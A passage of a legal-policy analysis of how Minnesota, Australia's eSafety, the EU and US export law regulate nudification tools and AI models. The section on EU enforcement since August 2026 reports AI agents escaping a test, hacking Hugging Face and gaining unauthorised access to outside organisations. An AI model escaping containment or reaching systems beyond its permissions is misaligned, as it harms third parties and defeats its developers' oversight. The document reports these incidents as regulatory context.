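Minnesota replies that it is regulating what a tool does, and that any speech belongs to the users, not xAI. Users can still make the strongman picture in Photoshop. The state also argues that parody is safe because the law covers only pictures realistic enough to convince a reasonable person. It says removal laws don't stop the harm at its source, because they work only after someone has found the image, while the injury to the victim begins when the tool makes it.

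The events of January support the state's last point, because images could not have been removed as fast as they appeared. The state's claim that the law ignores content is less convincing, because nobody can tell whether a tool breaks the law without looking at its pictures. The state's answer on satire is also incomplete, since a political image can be both realistic and satirical. American courts have faced the related question of whether computer files count as speech in cases about printable guns.

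xAI's objection to liability without knowledge deserves more weight than the state gives it. A filter that stopped 99.9% of 3 million attempts would still let 3,000 pictures through, and a company could do nearly everything right and break the law thousands of times. Requiring reasonable precautions instead would be fairer to a careful company, but the state would then have to prove that a company's filters were inadequate, which is harder than producing one picture. xAI's free-speech claim has a weakness of its own, because the company already forbids users to make nudified pictures of real people and has taken some of them to court for doing so.

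## Australia's action against nudify services and Hugging Face

Minnesota passed a new law to regulate nudification tools, but Australia's regulator, eSafety, already had rules that covered many of them. It began enforcing those rules almost four months before Grok's images spread. It acted against the companies behind several popular nudify services and persuaded the model host Hugging Face to change its terms. eSafety had started by getting pictures taken down, and it was now trying to influence the tools that make them and the model files behind those tools.

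### The 2024 standard

The main rules are in eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material) Industry Standard* (2024), which took effect on 22 December 2024. Designated internet services are websites and apps other than social media and messaging services, which have separate rules. The standard's most serious category, class 1A, covers child sexual exploitation, pro-terror material and extreme violence.

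A "high impact generative AI" service lets users produce material with machine learning models and "is capable of being used to generate synthetic high impact material". For an AI service, high impact material is explicit pornography or anything the classification board would refuse to classify. A service is exempt if its controls make the risk of such output "immaterial", so a chatbot that is exempt because of its filters can lose that exemption if they fail. According to eSafety's Senate briefing *Unlawful Material Codes and Standards* (2026), eSafety opened an investigation in January 2026 into whether xAI had complied with the standard, after reports that Grok had made child sexual exploitation material.

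The standard calls a model host a "model distribution platform". Such a service "has a purpose which includes making available machine learning models" and lets users upload them. The service includes each model on the site but not the pictures people make with downloaded models, although users must be able to report such pictures to the host.

The two categories carry different duties:

| Duty | High impact generative AI service | Model host |
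|---|---|---|
| Ban child exploitation and pro-terror material in its terms | Yes | Yes, and require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse |
| Prevent its AI features from generating such material | Yes | No |
| Test models regularly for this risk and adjust them | Yes | No |
| Search for known child abuse images | Yes | No |
| Remove such material after learning of it | Yes | Yes |
| Deter and disrupt misuse | Yes | Yes |
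| Investigate users' reports | Yes | Yes |
| Employ enough skilled safety staff | Yes | No |

A host that also lets users run models on its site to make explicit images still counts only as a host. This exception is hard to justify, because a company that generates the images on its own servers can filter them as any other AI service can.

The standard has a larger gap for nudify services. A service can fall into the high impact category because it makes explicit pictures of adults, but the duty to prevent harmful output covers only child exploitation and pro-terror material. In its briefing, eSafety acknowledged that it could not use the standard against systemic abuse involving images of adults. eSafety can still seek the removal of individual pictures.

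### What eSafety dropped for model hosts

The draft standard would have imposed more requirements on model hosts. eSafety's *Post consultation changes to the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024) lists five sections that no longer apply to them. Hosts would have had to maintain safety staff, invest in safety technology, and assess possible safety features before making major changes to their services. They would also have needed procedures for responding to eSafety and referring unresolved complaints to it, and would have had to tell users how to contact the agency.

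eSafety cited feedback that some of these duties were "disproportionate and infeasible", without specifying which were which. A duty to invest in new technology could be too much for a small host. But it is hard to see why a host could not answer the regulator's letters or display its contact details.

The objection to another proposed duty is more convincing. Hosts would have had to report how many of their models could foreseeably generate child abuse or pro-terror material. Many general-purpose image models could do so with the right prompt or a small adapter, so an accurate count might have included a large share of the image generators on the site. Hosts must now report only the models they have found to breach their terms. This is easier, but a host that never looks for breaches can truthfully report zero.

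eSafety also narrowed the definition of a model host to sites that carry models uploaded by users. A developer that offers its weights only on its own website therefore falls outside that category. Companies that supply models to businesses, which build them into their own services, have only minimal duties. eSafety explained that it was limiting the duties of these developers while the market developed and the government considered broader regulation. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the company that runs the finished tool.

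### Whether eSafety can order a model's removal

The standard does not let eSafety order a host to remove a named model. When a host learns that someone has used its service to store or share child exploitation material, it must "remove the material" as soon as practicable. When it learns that someone has used one of its models to generate such material, it "must take appropriate action", which, according to a note in the standard, can include "limiting access to the relevant model or models". The host's terms must give it the right to "remove or delete the relevant model from the service", but it does not have to use that right in every case.

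This flexibility is justified because a single known case of misuse is enough to trigger the duty. If removal were automatic, one offender could cause the removal of a model that thousands of people use lawfully. The host has to weigh the risk to Australians against the size and reach of its service. If eSafety takes it to court for not enforcing its terms, the host must present evidence of what it did and why that was appropriate.

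According to eSafety's *Registration of the Designated Internet Services Standard* (2024), the agency can respond to a breach with a formal warning or an infringement notice, accept a binding undertaking, or ask a court for a fine or an injunction. An injunction might require a host to delete a particular model, but a judge would have to grant it.

eSafety's power over a whole service is also indirect. Its Senate briefing states that "eSafety does not have the power to ban a service". It can ask the Federal Court to make a service unavailable to Australians, but only if the provider has broken a rule backed by a civil penalty on two occasions and the service poses a significant risk to community safety.

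The duty to act on a misused model extends beyond sexual images to pro-terror material, which includes instructions for a terrorist act. A host that learned someone had used one of its models to produce such instructions would have to act. The same clause would probably not require it to act on a model that criminals used to write malware for profit.

### Action against nudify services

eSafety's first formal step against a nudify provider came on 2 September 2025, when it warned a UK company that ran two of the world's most visited nudify sites. eSafety (2025) announced the warning six days later. It had found that Australian schoolchildren were using the sites to make fake nudes of their classmates. The company advertised undressing "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option, and eSafety threatened to seek penalties of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars if it did not comply.

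eSafety (2025) announced that the provider had withdrawn three services from Australia by late November. The provider cut off access itself, although the SBS headline *Deepfake 'nudify' services used by thousands of Australians blocked by government* suggests that the government did.

The next cases had a different legal basis, industry-drafted codes that came into force in March 2026. The codes require AI services that can make pornography to check that their users are adults. eSafety contacted an Argentina-based nudify provider soon afterwards and got no reply. In May, eSafety (2026) directed the provider to comply within 14 days, and warned that it could seek the same $49.5 million penalty and order search engines to stop listing the site. The provider then withdrew that service and two related ones.

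In June eSafety also directed another nudify service to comply. eSafety's *Notice Directing Compliance with Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2026), a direction of this kind dated 16 June, gave an unnamed provider until 16 July to introduce age checks before letting people view or generate pornography. It did not order the provider to close or to stop making fake nudes of adults.

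The table shows how long each step took. The first contact listed is the earliest one eSafety has described, so the full process may have taken longer.

| Company | First known contact | Effect in Australia | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK nudify provider | Formal warning, 2 September 2025 | Three services withdrawn by late November | Under three months |
| Argentina-based nudify provider | Unanswered approach, soon after the codes began in March 2026 | Three services withdrawn by 26 June | About three months |
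| Hugging Face | Date not published | New terms by November 2025 | Unknown |

The direction seems to have worked much faster than the whole process, because eSafety's later account implies that the Argentina-based provider met the 14-day deadline. Two weeks is still far longer than the 24 hours eSafety allows for removing a single image, but one direction can stop a service's whole output in Australia.

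None of these nudify cases needed a court. One possible reason is that a global website loses little by leaving Australia, while staying could mean a large fine and the loss of its search traffic. If so, the same threat would be weaker against a company that had to change its product worldwide.

eSafety can also put pressure on a service through the companies that distribute it. In August 2025 it warned the Portuguese company behind OmeTV, an app for video chats with strangers, for lacking measures to stop adults from contacting children. It then told Apple and Google that this finding required them to act under their own industry code. Both removed the app, although eSafety had not sent either company a formal app removal notice. A finding against an AI tool could work the same way if the tool had an app. A model file usually has no app to remove, so the equivalent distributor is the model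 host.

### What Hugging Face changed

eSafety approached Hugging Face because Australians had downloaded models from sites like it and used them to make child sexual exploitation material. Some of the images showed real children and survivors of sexual abuse. The agency had also seen nudify models on such sites. eSafety compares these hosts to app stores because they control how powerful models reach the public.

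After eSafety raised concerns, Hugging Face changed its terms of service. Everyone who uploads a model must now take steps to minimise the risk that people will use it to generate child exploitation or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns from a user's report or its own checks that an uploader has not taken these steps, Australian law requires it to enforce the term. The company could face a penalty of up to 49.5 million dollars if it fails to take appropriate action.

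A private host can usually delete any model it chooses, so the change matters mainly because it gives Hugging Face a legal duty to act. The uploader's duty remains vague because the standard does not list the steps that count as appropriate. A developer might remove abusive pictures from the training data or restrict downloads to approved users. Someone who uploads a model made for undressing people is unlikely to do either, but that failure gives the host a clear ground to remove the model.

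The new terms also apply more widely than the nudify withdrawals. The standard covers Hugging Face only where it serves people in Australia, but the company changed its terms for all account holders. Australia got a worldwide rule from a foreign company without the fight it had with X. The rule's subject matter helped, because few hosts would want to defend child abuse or terrorism.

Enforcement is harder because Hugging Face cannot see what people do with a model on their own computers. It may learn of misuse from the police, a researcher or a user, or notice a model whose page advertises a forbidden purpose. A harmful model with an innocent name and a vague description could stay up for a long time.

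It is unclear whether the change has led to the removal of any models. Neither eSafety's November 2025 announcement nor its January 2026 Senate briefing mentions any removals. Since 22 December 2025, the standard has allowed eSafety to demand an annual report, normally due within two months, on how many models a host found in breach and what it did about them. The standard does not require anyone to publish the figures.

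### How much the enforcement achieved

eSafety said on 26 June 2026 that Australia's seven most-used nudify services had either withdrawn or taken steps to comply (eSafety, *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*; date from MLex, *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says*, 2026).

Only three of the seven services were offline, and another had promised to comply within three weeks. The UK company's three former services had already returned under a new owner, with age checks. Those checks may keep many schoolchildren out, which was eSafety's main aim, but an adult who passes them can still make fake nude images of a colleague. The return of these services therefore undid much of the benefit of the withdrawal for adult victims.

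Outsiders cannot easily check the claim and have to rely on the regulator's own account of its success, because eSafety withholds the names of the services to avoid advertising them. Withholding them is sensible, and Justice Kennett suppressed the addresses of the Wakeley posts for a similar reason.

The three offline services had withdrawn only from Australia. Their landing pages were still visible, but the content was blurred and users could not log in. A student with a VPN might get past such a restriction, depending on how the service identifies Australians. People in other countries could still use the services to make fake nudes of Australians.

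Users may also have moved to other sites. Australian traffic to the Argentina-based service rose sharply in the six months before May 2026, a period that began at about the time the UK company withdrew. By March the service was getting nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month. The timing suggests that some users switched, although publicity about Grok in January could also have increased interest in such tools.

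The UK company's services had attracted about 100,000 visits a month. Even if every visit to the Argentina-based service in March came from their former users, those visits would have replaced only about 40% of that traffic. Other former users may have gone to sites that eSafety did not measure. The comparison is rough because eSafety has variously described the 100,000 figure as visitors, visits and views, and one person can make many visits.

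A better measure would be the number of victims. After the UK company left, Commissioner Julie Inman Grant predicted a "tangible impact" on the number of schoolchildren harmed. The Senate briefing records 55 reports of digitally altered intimate images in roughly the second half of 2025, up from 25 a year earlier. But the UK company withdrew only near the end of that period, so the increase is weak evidence of whether enforcement worked. The numbers are also small, and eSafety believes many victims never report.

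Neither the withdrawals nor Hugging Face's new terms affect models that people have already downloaded. Criminal law is one way to reach the people who have them. The *Criminal Code Amendment (Using Technology to Generate Child Abuse Material) Bill 2025* (Chaney, 2025) proposed new offences for creating, training or using tools that facilitate the production of child abuse material. Police could then act against a person who had such a tool at home, but would still have to find them first.

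### The new power over nudify tools

Australia's parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care law in November 2026. Companies that fail to deal with harmful content and features face fines of up to 5% of global revenue, according to Reuters' *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). The law also now lets eSafety issue removal and blocking notices for apps and websites mainly used or mainly designed to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

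Under the September draft, the Department of Infrastructure's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), eSafety could use such a notice to give an app store or search engine 24 hours to remove an app, or links to an app or website. The maximum penalty was 6,000 penalty units, 12 times the previous 500 for ignoring a removal notice. The recipient could ask a tribunal to review the decision. The House of Representatives later amended the bill, as the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) records, so the final details may differ.

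Unlike the age-check codes, the new notice can target a service that makes fake nudes of adults. But the draft covered only apps and websites and did not mention models or model hosts. An adapter for undressing people is neither an app nor a website, and Hugging Face is a website with many other uses. Grok would probably not be covered either, because making fake nudes is not its main purpose.

The rules for model hosts may also be temporary. The new law replaces the existing online codes, according to The News International's *Australia tightens rules on internet platforms with new harmful content law* (2026). The September draft would also have repealed the 2024 standard a year after the bill became law. The government's plan, described in the Office of Impact Analysis' *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, included a power to make new codes under the duty of care. If the final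 law kept the repeal, eSafety would need such a code, or an equally specific rule, to preserve the duty that led Hugging Face to change its terms.

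## The European Union: content orders, the DeepSeek app and the power to recall a model

Australia's regulator reached Hugging Face through rules written for websites in general. The European Union has gone further by giving the European Commission, its executive body, the power to have a whole AI model withdrawn or recalled. The Commission has held this power since 2 August 2026 and has not announced using it. European authorities have more experience with older laws, which Italian and German data protection regulators used against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in 2025. The app disappeared from Italian app stores within days, but the chatbot's website kept working and the model's weights could still be downloaded.

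### Orders under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024 to services that carry other people's content, from internet providers to social networks. Article 9 standardises the orders that national courts and authorities send them. An order must cite its legal basis, explain why the material is illegal, give exact web addresses or other details for finding it, and say how the recipient can challenge the order. The service must then tell the authority without undue delay whether it has acted and when. Article 9 sets no deadline for removal, unlike the one-hour rule for terrorist content.

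Article 9 also does not give authorities the power to issue orders. That power must come from another EU law or from national law, which also creates the service's duty to obey. If a country has no law under which officials can order a dangerous model off a website, the DSA does not give them that power.

### Notices, appeals and trusted flaggers

Under the DSA, a host is not liable for users' illegal material that it doesn't know about. Once it knows, it must act quickly or lose this protection. Hosts must also run a "notice and action" system, as Slaughter and May's *Digital Regulation Essentials* explains. Under Article 16, anyone can notify a host of where the material is and why it is illegal. The notice counts as knowledge only if a careful host could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination.

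A host that removes something must send the uploader a statement of reasons. All but the smallest platforms must accept complaints for six months, both from uploaders and from people whose notices they rejected. These platforms must involve a person in deciding each complaint. Anyone still unhappy can go to court or to an independent dispute body, whose decision does not bind the platform. Removed material does not return automatically after a set number of days, as it can under American copyright law.

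National regulators can name expert organisations as trusted flaggers, and platforms must deal with notices from these organisations first. The platform still decides how to act on each notice. An institute that tests AI models could perhaps seek this status so that platforms would read its warnings sooner.

These formal routes account for a small part of what platforms remove. Truong and colleagues found that platforms attribute nearly all their removals to breaches of their own terms.

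The Commission itself supervises platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover, and it can impose interim measures if it sees a likely breach and an urgent risk of serious harm to users. It has imposed its largest fines so far for weak systems rather than for failure to remove particular items. According to Mishcon de Reya's *The Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission fined the online marketplaces Temu €200 million in May 2026 and AliExpress €550 million in July for failing to deal properly with the risk of illegal products.

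In August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine (European Commission, *Gesetz über digitale Dienste*, 2026). OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks of the service as a whole. This duty resembles Australia's safety standard more than a removal order.

### Whether weights can be illegal content

A site such as Hugging Face stores files for its users and offers them to the public, so it fits the DSA's definitions of a hosting service and an online platform. Neither definition depends on what the files contain.

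It is less clear when a file of weights is illegal. The DSA's definition covers information that breaks EU or national law "in itself or in relation to an activity". Weights could be illegal in themselves if they contain something the law forbids, such as the unlicensed song lyrics the Munich court found in OpenAI's models. They could also be illegal because of how someone supplies them, for example if a company releases a model in the EU without meeting its legal duties.

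A model that could produce something illegal if asked is harder to classify. Many ordinary image generators fit that description, so calling all such models illegal content would stretch the definition.

The rule on detailed legal examination further limits what a notice can achieve. If a page advertises an adapter for undressing classmates, the host can judge it by reading the description. But if a notice warns that a chemistry model gives usable weapon instructions after 40 carefully chosen prompts, the host would have to run the model and find an expert to check the answers, so it could probably ignore the notice without losing its protection. Article 16 is therefore likely to work best against uploaders who advertise an illegal purpose. An authority worried about a model that isn't advertised that way would need a binding order.

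### Equivalent content and worldwide orders

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland*, decided on 3 October 2019, the EU's Court of Justice considered how many copies such an order can cover. A Facebook user had posted insults about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian Green politician, alongside an article with her photo. An Austrian court ordered Facebook to stop publishing her picture with the same claims or equivalent ones, and Facebook blocked the post in Austria. Austria's Supreme Court then asked the Court of Justice how far such an order could go, given that EU law forbids countries to make hosts monitor everything their users store, a ban the DSA has kept.

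The Court of Justice held that a national court can order a host to remove identical copies of an illegal post, whoever posts them. The order can also cover posts that are worded differently but carry essentially the same message, provided it specifies what to look for. The host must be able to find these posts with automated search tools, without having to assess for itself whether each one is illegal.

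For models, this test would easily cover identical files, which a host can find by comparing hashes. It could probably also cover compressed copies if the order listed their hashes. Fine-tuning may have removed the dangerous ability, left it unchanged or made it worse, so the host would have to test each fine-tuned version, which is the kind of independent assessment the court ruled out. An order against a model "and all its variants" would therefore be open to challenge.

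The court also held that EU law does not prevent an order with worldwide effect, as long as the order respects international law, and it left national courts to decide whether to issue one. Justice Kennett relied on similar concerns about other countries' authority when he refused to extend the worldwide injunction against X. The DSA limits an order's territorial reach to what its purpose strictly requires. A worldwide order might meet that test more easily for model weights than for insults, because a single download can defeat a geo-block.

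### Italy's order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek released its chatbot app in January 2025, along with the weights of the R1 model behind it. On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected and whether it stored that data in China. The Garante was acting under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. DeepSeek had 20 days to reply, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint.

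The two companies behind the chatbot answered the next day. They claimed that they had not entered the Italian market, that the GDPR did not apply to them, and that they had removed the app from Italian app stores. On 30 January the Garante confirmed that the app was gone but found that the website still worked for registered users. It issued its order that day.

The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) required the companies to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante found that they had answered its questions inadequately, had no representative in the EU, and stored data in China without the required safeguards. Their privacy policy was available only in English and didn't give a legal basis for each use of data. The companies had 60 days to challenge the order in court and could face a fine or a criminal penalty for ignoring it.

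*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes Italy as having banned the DeepSeek app within 72 hours. By the Garante's own dates, its order came two days after its request for information. But the order did not remove the app, because DeepSeek had already withdrawn it after receiving the request.

DeepSeek did little more than that to comply. Months later, Longo found in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that Italians could still use the website and that the app still worked for people who had already installed it.

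The Garante wrote to an association of internet providers about the breach, but it could not demand a block because no Italian law allowed blocking for privacy violations. The association did not include the largest providers, and without a legal duty its members blocked nothing. Italian law does require providers to block pirated football streams and illegal betting sites. The Garante told Longo that without a similar power it would be "impossible to enforce our measures".

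### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

Berlin's regulator tried to get around this problem by going to the app stores. On 6 May it had first asked DeepSeek to remove its apps from German stores voluntarily, stop sending data to China, or meet the legal conditions for sending it there, but DeepSeek did none of these (Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection, 2025). A fine was not realistic because the regulator could not have enforced it in China, according to Matussek in *Apple, Google warned by Germany that DeepSeek is illegal*.

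On 27 June the regulator sent notices under Article 16 of the DSA to the companies that run Apple's and Google's app stores in Europe, reporting the app as illegal content. The legal ground was Article 46(1) of the GDPR. The EU has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a company that transfers personal data there must provide safeguards. The regulator concluded that DeepSeek had not shown that it provided them.

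Both stores refused to block the app. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection announced in its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, that it would complain to the stores under Article 20 and might then go to a dispute body. These steps might not remove the app, because a dispute body cannot bind the stores.

| Date in 2025 | Step | Legal ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Garante questions DeepSeek | GDPR | DeepSeek withdraws the app from Italian stores by the next day |
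| 30 January | Garante orders DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data | GDPR, Article 58(2)(f) | Website and installed apps keep working |
| 6 May | Berlin asks DeepSeek to withdraw the app or fix its data transfers | GDPR, Article 46(1) | DeepSeek does not comply |
| 27 June | Berlin notifies Apple and Google | DSA, Article 16 | Both refuse to block the app |

The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks Berlin's approach was wrong, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns*. He argues that European guidelines do not count it as a "transfer" when a foreign company collects data directly from users in the EU. He also objects that a notice is only an allegation, which leaves Apple and Google to judge a complicated privacy dispute. He would use the DSA only as a last resort against uncooperative companies with no base in the EU, and then through a binding Article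 9 order that the recipient can appeal.

Berlin might answer the point about transfers with its annual report, which describes DeepSeek passing users' data on to processors in China. If those are separate companies, that second step could count as a transfer. Christakis is more persuasive about the notice, since what counts as a transfer is the sort of detailed legal question that hosts don't have to answer under Article 16. But his remedy also has a difficulty, because Article 9 creates no power to issue orders and the GDPR's corrective powers are aimed at the companies that process the data. Berlin would still have needed a law that let it give orders to an app store.

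### Why the weights stayed online

Authorities in 13 jurisdictions investigated DeepSeek after its launch, according to CEPS, though anyone could still download the weights from Hugging Face and elsewhere. CEPS treats this as evidence that enforcement failed, but neither Italy nor Berlin had demanded that anyone remove the weights. Their legal grounds would also have applied poorly to the weights, because both regulators were worried about users' conversations being sent to China, which doesn't happen when someone runs the model on their own computer.

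Data protection law could reach weights for another reason. Berlin's annual report points out that if a model has absorbed someone's personal data during training, that data may be impossible to delete without deleting the whole model or retraining it to "unlearn" the information. For a published open model, the data would have to be removed from every copy. The regulator uses this problem to explain why people must be able to object before training starts, which suggests it has little hope of recovering the copies afterwards.

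### The power to recall a model

The AI Act is the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It gives the Commission direct authority over providers of general-purpose models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may request three things "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to meet the basic duties of a provider, such as documenting the model and appointing a representative in the EU
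- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk across the EU
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

A systemic risk is a risk of large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights that comes from the abilities of the most powerful models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, can test a model itself or appoint experts to do so. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by alerting the Office.

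Article 93 sets no separate test for a recall, so the Commission could in theory request one without an evaluation. A court would still expect the measure to be proportionate. Before making a request, the AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the case.

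Although the Act uses the word "request", Article 101 lets the Commission fine a provider that ignores one up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

The ordinary procedure is slow. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) gives a provider at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it. The regulation also lets the Commission demand access to a model's weights and require the provider to switch off logging that would track the testing.

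For emergencies, Article 5(3) of these rules provides something close to a removal order. Before it opens proceedings, the Commission can impose interim measures if it finds a likely breach and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The rules do not set a minimum period for the provider to respond first, so interim measures could be much faster than a recall.

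A provider might contest this emergency power in court. The Commission based the rules on two articles of the AI Act under which it settles the details of evaluations and of proceedings for fines. The provider could argue that keeping a model off the market is more than a procedural detail. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that interim measures only let it do so sooner.

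### Open weights and providers outside the EU

Article 93 can apply to models released for free. According to Springlex's copy of the article, the Act's definition of making a model available on the market covers both free and paid supply, provided that it is part of a commercial activity. Open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk.

The meaning of a recall is much less clear for an open model. The Act defines a recall for AI systems, which are finished products, and Article 93 applies the word to models without redefining it. A provider of a hosted model can cut off access for users in the EU, but the developer of an open model can only stop offering the file there.

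The power also applies only to providers. If a hobbyist has posted a copy of a withdrawn model on Hugging Face, the Commission cannot use Article 93 to make Hugging Face delete it. The Commission could tell Hugging Face that the copy is illegal content under the DSA. But sharing a file for free may not count as commercial activity, in which case the copy might not break the AI Act.

Fine-tunes are another gap. Commission guidelines from 2025 generally treat someone who modifies a model as the provider of a new one only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Hardly any hobbyist fine-tunes or adapters would come near that threshold.

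Providers outside the EU must follow the Act if they offer a model in the EU, and they must appoint a representative there. This gives the Commission a contact, but CEPS notes that a representative has no control over copies of the file. A foreign company with large European sales still has a strong reason to obey, but one that denies being in the market, as DeepSeek did in Italy, has much less to lose by refusing.

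CEPS proposes giving hosts such as GitHub and Hugging Face duties of their own, since files pass through them, and calls this "the one lever Europe hasn't yet pulled". The DSA already requires hosts to act on illegal content they know about, so this slightly overstates the gap. But the DSA lacks an equivalent of Australia's rule that a host must take appropriate action after learning that someone has misused a model it hosts. An EU version of that rule would cover copies that the developer no longer controls.

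### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office began by sending formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that more than 30 providers received them, mostly companies that were not already in informal contact with the office. This fits the office's stated preference, described in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), for "technical compliance dialogues" before it uses its formal powers.

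The Commission's tone hardened after several incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, got into other organisations' systems. One of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

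No recall followed. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 9 October the Commission also convened its scientific panel for a special meeting on loss of control of AI models (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*). Formal proceedings could open in December or January, but on 4 December the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

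The incidents may be a poor test of Article 93. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. The Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers both incidents. The Commission could reply that the exemption doesn't extend to testing in real-world conditions, although neither company meant its test to reach real targets. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the case told Bloomberg the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks.

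Even if the Commission wins that argument, a recall would be poorly suited to the danger, because it takes a model away from customers and these models did their damage during their developers' own tests. An order to contain the tests better would be more useful.

The office also has limited capacity. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU's cybersecurity agency can help with some of the work, and by 10 September it was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But checking whether a model is dangerous enough to recall takes much longer than checking whether a video shows a stabbing.

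### The ban on nudification tools

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited AI tools that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The maximum penalty is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, more than double the percentage for ignoring a recall.

On the afternoon the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudify sites were still reachable in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The figure comes from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation. The ten sites together had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU.

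A check on the first day shows how few sites left voluntarily, but not how well the ban will work once authorities enforce it. Australia needed about three months to get individual nudify providers to withdraw. The one site that had apparently left was subject to Estonian law. The threat of a fine may work better on companies based in the EU, but one case is weak evidence for that.

Roughly 84% of the visits came from outside the EU, so even an EU geo-block that no one could evade would leave most of the traffic unaffected.

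The ban may not cover model files either. The Act's prohibitions apply to AI systems, and a file of weights usually becomes a system only when someone adds an interface or other software. It is therefore uncertain whether an adapter for undressing people counts as a system. Australia's new notice against nudify apps and websites seems to have the same gap.

The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they prevent such tools from spreading. These companies have offices in the EU and control app stores, search results and advertising, so they are easier to reach than the people who run nudify sites. The ban should also make notices to them more effective. Apple and Google could treat DeepSeek's data transfers as a legal dispute they could not settle themselves, but recognising an app that offers to undress people in photographs takes much less legal analysis.

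## Two US export-control orders: printable gun files in 2013 and Claude Fable 5 in 2026

The European Commission has not yet used its power to recall an AI model, but in June 2026 the US government got two Anthropic models taken offline worldwide with a single letter. It relied on export law, which lets officials require a licence before anyone sends sensitive goods or technical information abroad. The State Department had sent a similar letter in May 2013, ordering a Texas group to take down its files for a printable gun. Each letter came about three days after the release. Anthropic took its models offline within hours. The Texas group also complied, but copies of its files are still on the internet.

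### The Liberator files

The Liberator is a single-shot plastic pistol that people can make with a 3D printer. It was designed by Defense Distributed, a group run by Cody Wilson, then a law student. According to *3-D Printing and Firearms Revisited*, an article in a University of North Carolina law journal, the group released the files on 5 May 2013. On 8 May the State Department demanded that it take them down, along with files for nine other printable gun components.

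The department cited the Arms Export Control Act and its regulations, known as ITAR, which restrict the export of "technical data" about weapons. People abroad could download the files, so the department treated posting them on a public website as a possible export. It had not yet decided whether ITAR covered the files, but it told the group to treat them as controlled until it made a final determination (AIwire, 2013). The removal was therefore provisional, like the Australian court's temporary injunction against X.

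Wilson agreed to take the files off the group's servers, but told Forbes that removing all the data from public access "might be an impossible standard". By then people had downloaded the Liberator files more than 100,000 times in two days, according to Motherboard's *After 100,000 Downloads, State Department Orders 3D-Printed Gun Files Taken Down*. TheGunMag reported that more of the early downloads went to Spain than to the United States. The files soon appeared on BitTorrent too, according to Digital Trends' *3D-printed gun schematics surface on BitTorrent after takedown order*.

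The number of downloads probably overstates the danger. Many people must have downloaded the files only out of curiosity, and Motherboard saw no sign at the time that anyone was printing the guns. The order also constrained Defense Distributed more than it limited access to the files, since the group kept them off its own website for five years.

### From the lawsuit to the 2018 settlement

Defense Distributed asked the State Department for formal rulings on its designs. According to Lawfare, the department found that six of the original files were controlled. This suggests that the 2013 letter also led to the removal of files that ITAR did not cover.

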